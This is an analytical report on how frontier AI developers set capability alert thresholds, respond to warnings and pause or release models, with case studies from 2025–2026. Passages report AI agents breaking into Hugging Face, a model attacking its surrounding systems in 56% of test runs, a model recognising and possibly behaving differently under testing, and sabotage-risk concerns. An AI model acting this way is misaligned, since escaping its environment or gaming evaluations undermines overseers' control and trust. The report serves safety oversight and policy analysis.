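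In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms or new post-training techniques could produce dangerous capabilities even if total training compute stayed constant. They therefore want developers to defend their assumption that they are tracking every factor that will differ between today's models and stronger future ones. This assumption is hard to defend because developers can't list factors that haven't been invented yet.

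A new training method can also make a forecast too high. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January results, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its compute budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise total spending by only 9%, but if the share is half, the same increase multiplies total spending by 5.5. So far, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite of a slowdown, perhaps because AI came into use in research before the predicted slowdown began.

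A developer that changes its training method can correct its forecast by comparing a small model trained the new way with an otherwise identical one trained the old way. The first large model trained the new way still needs frequent tests during training, even if the old trend puts the next round of tests much later.

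## What a warning obliges a developer to do

A developer can use a forecast to estimate when to expect an alert. Once the alert comes, staff have to check whether the result is real, judge how far the model still is from the critical threshold and choose mitigations. Someone then has to decide whether training and deployment can continue, and whom to tell.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have procedures for responding to a warning, but only Google DeepMind still sets a formal alert threshold below the critical one. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may already have reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and it now weighs all the evidence together in its Risk Reports.

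### From an alert to a decision

| Step | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result and judge the distance | Unnamed staff, with outside experts "as needed" | Internal subject-matter experts | Safety Advisory Group |
| Choose mitigations | Unnamed staff, in a response plan | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group recommends |
| Decide whether to continue | "the appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
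| People told | Governments, in some cases | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff and public | Public, at major releases |

OpenAI describes the steps in the most detail. Staff compile the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. A score above the indicative threshold isn't enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the group also considers how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has crossed, or order a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside testers. If a model seems likely to cross the threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. The group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation.

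OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its approach was still based on this framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before public release. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group's involvement may not be automatic.

At Anthropic, colleagues look for weaknesses in the experts' risk assessment before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the case for continuing depends largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

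None of the three companies explains how to convert the distance from the threshold into months, although the choice of mitigations depends on how many months are left.

An alert may also stay inside the company. In 2024, Google DeepMind was exploring whether to notify outside bodies as soon as a model reached the alert threshold. Under version 3.1, the company aims to inform governments only if a model has reached a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. By then, a government would have lost all the time to prepare that the alert could have given it.

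### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's first policy had the strictest response, committing the company to pause training after an alert unless the next level of safeguards was ready. If a model turned out to have already passed the danger level, staff would lock down its weights at once, and senior managers would meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

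Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
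- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

This leaves out the case in which a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to continue is greatest. It also leaves out a model that crosses only the threshold for biological weapons, although Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that kind of misuse. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

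Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

In 2023, Anthropic took the opposite position. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it refused to count other companies' language models in the baseline when it measured the risk from its own.

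The newer argument works better for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so withholding a second model prevents little misuse. But suppose two companies each run a model that has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster within a year without anyone misusing it. The total risk is about 4%, and a pause by either company cuts it to 2%. Anthropic could have kept its commitment on misalignment unconditional and made only its commitment on misuse depend on its rivals.

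OpenAI has loosened its conditions for release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that its 2025 framework allowed high-risk models to be released with safeguards. OpenAI holds that reducing risk doesn't generally require making a model less capable.

Fortune added that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is more restrictive than this suggests. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, if the least careful company lowered its standards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level.

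The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI said too little about how sure it had to be of its safeguards. The post adds that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Later events supported the second objection. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the update in August 2026, when it found that Astra might have reached that level.

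Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, the company could already choose extra protocols instead of a hold if an alert came before mitigations were ready. Under version 3.1, an alert leads to an assessment and a response plan, with no mention of a hold. Firm conditions, such as adequate security for the weights, begin only at the critical threshold. Presumably development would stop if the company didn't meet them, though this isn't explicit in the framework. Between the alert and the critical threshold, Google DeepMind has time to prepare but no stated duty to slow down if its preparations fall behind.

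Google DeepMind gives two reasons for its flexible approach. It can't always anticipate which mitigations future models will need, and some mitigations do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies mitigations as part of normal development, before models reach critical thresholds. That reduces the risk of starting too late, but outsiders can't tell whether the work is on schedule.

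OpenAI has since proposed a common rule that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, the rule is meant to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. The outlet also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite the competitive disadvantage. A company can evidently pause voluntarily, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so without a commitment.

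### The slowest safeguard sets the buffer

Some mitigations take almost no time. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Restricting access is also quick, because a company can release a model to a few customers it has already vetted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI did this in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work.

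Securing the weights takes much longer. The measures in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework range from locking down storage to using hardware that lets hardly anyone read the weights, even with a colleague's approval. A company can't install specialised chips across its data centres in the weeks after an alert. Anthropic has started what it calls "moonshot" research projects to protect against the best-resourced attackers, so nobody knows how long that protection will take to develop.

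Anthropic's earlier safeguards give some idea of how long preparation takes. In September 2023, the company was already preparing its third level of protection, meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. In October 2024, it had many of the security measures in place but was still building the deployment safeguards. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 35x a year, effective compute would grow about 47x in those 13 months, compared with the company's intended buffer of 6x. The work might have gone faster if a model had urgently needed the protection.

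A developer can build several safeguards at once, so it needs as much time as the slowest one takes. Suppose access limits take a day, misuse filters two months and better security a year. If models gain 35x a year, they gain about 1.8x while the developer builds the filters and 35x while it improves security. If the developer based its buffer on the average time, a little under five months, thieves would have more than seven months to steal a dangerous model before the better security was ready.

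OpenAI faced this problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after it found that the model might have reached the Critical level. It required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. It also needed to move Astra's training and testing into more strongly isolated environments, which it had begun strengthening weeks earlier, after the break-in at Hugging Face. But 11 days after the finding, a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them.

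The monitoring could not replace the isolation, because monitoring is meant to detect an escape and isolation is meant to prevent one. A buffer based on the time needed to extend monitoring would have been too short. OpenAI paused work to make up for the missing lead time.

A buffer of 35x would trigger alerts for models that are far from dangerous. It makes more sense to start the slowest work before any alert, so that only the quicker safeguards have to be finished within the buffer. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical threshold in advance, which allows an early start. But it also says it may choose the specific mitigations only when a model reaches the threshold. That can work for a misuse filter, but it is too late for a safeguard that takes a year to build.

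### Moving the alert threshold

A response plan under Google DeepMind's version 3.1 may include changing the alert threshold, as long as the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical threshold. This is reasonable in principle, because the company means to set alert thresholds only slightly below critical ones. If a model reaches the alert threshold while still far from the critical one, the alert threshold was set too low.

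It is hard to show that the model is distant. A model that sometimes succeeds could fail a handful of simulated attacks by chance, so testers who wanted to move the threshold would need stronger evidence, such as the model also failing easier versions of the same attacks when it has ample time and good tools. They should also decide what counts as "distant" before they see the results.

Even honest revisions can make a set of thresholds less safe. Suppose a company sets ten alert thresholds, five too low and five too high. The low ones trip early, and staff raise them after finding that the model is far from dangerous. The high ones don't trip, so nobody re-examines them. After a few years, all the remaining errors are on the dangerous side, although every revision was justified. To avoid this, a company also has to check the thresholds that haven't tripped. Google DeepMind reviews its framework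 at least once a year, which gives it a chance to lower some of them.

Anthropic has changed thresholds more openly. Under its first policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", and reaching it now leads to more tests and faster preparation. It explained that it no longer thought these abilities called for the stronger safeguards at the level it had originally chosen. Outsiders can disagree with that judgement, but they can see what changed.

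A July 2026 change to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is harder to assess. The threshold covers either a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement.

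The reason is plausible, but the rule could hide a danger. If AI doubles the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it, progress looks normal. When the shortage ends, the pace doubles, and this measure will have given the company no warning. The timing also invites suspicion, because by February Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold.

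Anthropic's rules for changing its policy provide some protection against dismissing a warning because it is inconvenient. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of differences. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to publish a new alert threshold or name the person who approves it, so outsiders may not be able to tell an honest correction from an excuse.

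### Acting on "cannot rule out"

One argument for treating "cannot rule out" as a crossing is that tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI regards any single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. If the company had to prove a crossing before it acted, it would often act late.

The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for dangerous capabilities. If a developer has to act only when tests prove that its model has crossed a threshold, it can continue with poor tests, and better ones can only add to its obligations. If it also has to act when it cannot rule out a crossing, it has a reason to invest in tests that can show a safe model is below the threshold.

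The cautious reading of Astra turned out to be right. Twenty-five days after its first finding, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had convinced it that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that evidence before tightening its controls, its staff would have worked with a dangerous model under weaker protection for more than three weeks. However, one case can't show how often such suspicions are correct.

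The main argument against this standard is that nobody can prove a capability is absent. As models reach the ceiling of more test suites, "cannot rule out" could apply to every new model, and the phrase would no longer distinguish a 1% chance that a model has crossed the threshold from a 60% chance.

False alarms also waste money, time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delay. Caution can also keep useful tools from defenders. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. If OpenAI had shelved the model, those flaws might have stayed open for longer. OpenAI instead limited access to vetted customers, which kept much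 of this benefit while reducing the risk of misuse.

How likely a crossing has to be before a company acts should depend on what the action costs. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, *H* the expected harm that a safeguard would then prevent and *K* the cost of the safeguard, the safeguard is worthwhile when

*pH* > *K*

Suppose a model past the threshold has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage without safeguards, so *H* is $10 billion. Monitoring that costs $50 million and prevents this harm is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%. A long halt that costs $2 billion is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%. Even frequent false alarms can be acceptable if the response is cheap. If only one alarm in twenty is real, twenty rounds of monitoring cost $1 billion and prevent an expected $10 billion of harm. These figures are invented, and deaths don't convert neatly into dollars,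 but 0.5% and 20% are far enough apart that a single rule for every response would work badly.

Companies already vary how strongly they respond to warnings. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but was unsure enough to write a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra on suspicion alone, but let some training continue under the new controls. If a model has reached the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

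OpenAI's monitoring rules follow the same logic on a smaller scale. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty is enough to trigger a pause because staff can easily restart the run.

A developer needs more evidence than a warning to halt development or cancel a release, but it shouldn't use uncertainty to put off the decision indefinitely. It can estimate the probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold, name the tests that would change its mind, and set a date for them. If the date passes without an answer, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

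## Warnings given since 2025 and what followed

Since early 2025, leading AI companies have warned at least seven times that one of their models was close to a dangerous capability level or might already have reached it. After four of these warnings, the company went on to treat the level as reached.

Outsiders can't measure the true lead times, only the days between a company's public warning and the date it began to treat the threshold as crossed. Staff may have seen the danger weeks before the public warning, which would make the true lead time longer than this count. It would be shorter if the model gained the capability before anyone confirmed it.

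### Google DeepMind's cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched in late March 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, reports that a newer version had also reached it. Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved 4 of the 12 hardest single-skill exercises and 3 of the 13 hardest exercises in a separate suite of autonomous attacks. By then Google DeepMind had put mitigations in place and was testing more often.

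The exercises indirectly measure what an attack costs. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of that phase AI could automate. If a model can do the expensive phases, more people can afford the attack.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve hard exercises but none of the thirteen complete attacks. Outside testers found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better still at hacking but also stayed below the critical threshold, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Google DeepMind also tested it in Deep Think mode and found no sign that the extra computing power made it more capable. The mode did considerably worse once the cost of running the model was taken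 into account, which matters because attackers also have to pay for computing time.

After an alert, Google DeepMind can no longer assume that its next model will stay below the critical threshold, so it has to check each new one. For two smaller models, it did this with a shortened assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, except in cyber, where staff ran additional tests and found both models below the critical threshold. The company said it did this because neither model was materially more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the dangerous domains. Yet Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 49% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Programming is a different skill from hacking, which Google DeepMind did test, but a model can evidently improve a great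 deal at related work without triggering a new full assessment.

Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave it only to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, with paying developers and subscribers to follow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the current version of Argon's model card 13 October. thezvi sums up the card's frontier safety assessment as unable to rule out "various thresholds". The safety report is milder on cyber, saying only that Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the critical level.

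Google DeepMind's cyber alert has been on for about 18 months, and the company has not declared that a model has crossed the critical threshold. At Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year, effective compute would have grown about 200x in that time, far more than the 6x buffer that Google DeepMind aimed for in 2024. Perhaps the alert came much too early, or hacking skill depends less on effective compute than the company expected. The threshold may also have moved, because Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions in September 2025, after the alert. The company used the time to build harder tests and strengthen its safeguards.

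### Google DeepMind's alert for biological and other weapons

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind announced that Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model gave detailed technical information and could help with some stages of some paths to harm. The company could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical threshold.

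Google DeepMind released the model anyway, with safeguards designed as if it had reached the critical threshold. They included measures to stop dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and the power to close abusive accounts. In an internal safety case, the company argued that these safeguards dealt with the risks it had found. The model's weights already had the level of security that the framework recommended for that threshold, so the safeguard that takes longest to put in place was ready in time.

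In November, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had shown Deep Think was below the critical threshold. The company had changed the threshold's definition since August. The August definition covered models that could significantly help an actor with few resources use scientific protocols, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The November definition covered models that could help actors with low to medium resources in set scenarios, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. It is unclear which definition the company applied to Deep Think.

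Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, which its predecessor, Deep Think, had reached. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

That may still be the right result. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that an attacker needs, but that knowledge isn't enough for an attack. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro also found that it mainly saved time. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better analysis and how much from the new definition. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place, which limits the damage if the new definition is too lenient.

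The margin below the alert threshold may also be shrinking. In November, the company described the information Gemini 3 Pro provided as "accurate and occasionally actionable". In February, it described the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro as "highly accurate and actionable", but still too incomplete at critical stages to reach the threshold.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3, the company's third level of safeguards. It activated those safeguards 87 days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

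In one test, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It called the activation precautionary and left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at the second level.

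The new safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous weapons information in conversations. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so copying them out would take a thief a long time, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

A company could not easily build the ASL-3 safeguards from nothing in 87 days. Anthropic had been preparing them since September 2023, 20 months before it activated them. The February warning helped its staff decide when the work had to be finished. The Opus 4 case is therefore weak evidence on whether three months' notice is enough.

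### Anthropic and automated AI research

Anthropic had more difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its automated tests could no longer determine whether the model had reached that threshold. It surveyed 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, based on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like".

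The employees knew the model's weaknesses from daily use, but they were judging their own company's product, and 16 opinions can't show how far the model was from the threshold. Anthropic responded with a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. By early October 2026, no one had declared a crossing of the threshold since the warning, so its lead time can't be measured yet.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the concern was reasonable. In November, nine months after the warning, METR estimated that the company's pace of improvement was 1.9 times what it had been. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, as METR very tentatively suggests, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, not far from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be a doubling, although METR and Anthropic may not measure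 the pace in the same way.

Google's research does not seem to have sped up as much. In October, Google DeepMind reported that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, though some parts of the work were becoming automated.

### OpenAI's High level in biology

On 25 February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The warning appeared in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI repeated it in April in the card for its reasoning model o3. In June, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI said it was preparing with stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and additional security controls.

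On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. The company treated it as its first High model in biology and applied the safeguards for that level. This was 142 days after the February warning and about a month after the June plan. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and presented the High classification as a precaution.

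The February warning was right about the direction, but its only timeframe was "the near future". A team also needs an internal forecast to plan five months of work around that warning.

### OpenAI's High level in cyber

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 27% of a set of hacking exercises in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved 76% of them in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level.

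OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X on 23 January 2026 that the company would reach this level "soon" (CISO Marketplace, 2026). The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February, again as a precaution. The lead time was 57 days from the December announcement and 13 days from Altman's post.

To prevent cyber misuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers on conversations, and looks for abuse afterwards so that it can act against those responsible. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February. This stepwise approach works as long as each model is only somewhat more dangerous than the last. Astra tested this approach six months later.

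### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

After testing Astra for only a few days, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cyber. It published this warning on 7 August and declared on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

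By September, OpenAI had found that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a newer version of the test with 20 severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

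Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence for the condition about finding and exploiting flaws, although the definition refers to "many" systems and these are only two. They are weaker evidence that Astra could plan a whole attack, but OpenAI's framework requires only one of the conditions.

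OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, only some of it because of the cyber warning. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August under new security requirements. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. The pause that followed the cyber warning covered only internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls.

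OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted customers in November, has the same Critical rating.

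OpenAI's own tests suggest that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, because even zero attempts in 50 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

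OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion, and Astra may have had the capability from the start. The High rating in February was a more useful early warning because it came six months before the company suspected a Critical model. But OpenAI still had to stop work in August because some of its environments weren't secure enough.

### How often the notice was long enough

All four models that a company treated as past a threshold had safeguards at launch. Anthropic had them ready for Opus 4, and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, without announcing a pause. OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release. If enough warning means having safeguards ready at launch without an announced pause or delay, companies had enough in three of the four cases.

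The standard is easy to meet, however, because the company chooses the launch date. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex received their new status on the day they launched, and Astra received its status two days before launch. These dates depend more on when the company planned to launch than on when the capability grew. A company that delays launch until its safeguards are ready will seem to have had enough notice, even if the warning came late.

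It would be more informative to know whether the safeguards were ready when the model first had the capability inside the company, but launch dates don't show this for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex. For Astra, the safeguards probably weren't ready. If the model OpenAI tested in early August already met the Critical threshold, staff had been using it in environments that the company then judged too weak.

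Whether OpenAI's lead times are getting shorter depends on which announcement counts as the warning. By one count they were 142, 57 and 25 days, but measured from the June plan and Altman's post, the first two fall to about 30 and 13 days, and the trend disappears. The cases also cover different dangers, so they can't show whether developers are getting better or worse at giving notice.

### How often "cannot rule out" was the trigger

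In all four cases, the company first acted because it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. Astra is the only one for which the company later announced that tests had confirmed a crossing. In a fifth case, in August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had crossed a threshold, but later concluded that the model was below it.

Of the five suspicions, one proved correct and one proved wrong. For the other three models, the companies put safeguards in place without establishing whether the suspicion was correct. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often such a suspicion is justified, but they show that the policies have worked differently from their original design. An alert was supposed to come while a model was clearly below the critical threshold, but only Google DeepMind's cyber alert has worked that way for long. Anthropic and OpenAI published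 general warnings about future models, then acted when they could no longer show that a particular model was safe.

### Why the record is hard to check

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies that built the models. They chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant. Google DeepMind had outside testers evaluate Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods, but its report summarises the findings without naming the testers, and the company's own experts judged whether those findings agreed with the internal results.

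Some of the secrecy is justified. Google DeepMind did not publish the details of its scenarios for biological and other weapons because they could help an attacker. But without the scenarios, the test questions or the score that sets off an alert, nobody outside the company can check whether Deep Think was close to the critical threshold or well below it.

Reports can also come too late to serve as warnings. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and customers were using it before they could have read about the alert.

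Argon's safety report has 217 pages, but thezvi complains that it often gives scores without enough context to interpret them. He also accuses Google of switching the comparison between two older models so that Argon always comes out ahead. He notes that Argon recognises that it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and he finds evidence both for and against this affecting its results. If Argon behaves differently in tests, even a fully published score could understate the danger.

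The record also leaves out any crossing that nobody noticed, so three successes out of four probably overstates how well the warnings work. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That doesn't prove that OpenAI had missed a crossing, because Hugging Face may not have been the kind of hardened target that the definition of Critical requires.

### The cases compared

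Lead times run from the first public warning listed to the date on which the company treated the threshold as crossed.

| Case | What the tests showed | Warning | Treated as crossed | Lead time | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Strong on single skills; Gemini 3 Pro completed no full attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched March 2025 | No declared crossing | None yet, after about 18 months | Added mitigations, tested more often, limited early access to Argon |
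| Google DeepMind, biological and other weapons | Deep Think helped with some stages of harm | 1 August 2025 | No; ruled out by November 2025 | None | Released with extra safeguards and kept them |
| Anthropic, biological and other weapons | Opus 4 users' plans scored about 2.5 times as high | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025, as a precaution | 87 days | Activated ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, AI research | Tests could not settle the question for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No declared crossing by early October 2026 | None yet | Wrote a report on sabotage risk |
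| OpenAI, biology, High | Models close to helping novices | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025, as a precaution | 142 days | Launched ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Hacking score rose from 27% to 76% | December 2025 | 5 February 2026, as a precaution | 57 days | Launched GPT-5.3-Codex with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026, after further tests | 25 days | Paused some internal work, limited advanced cyber access |
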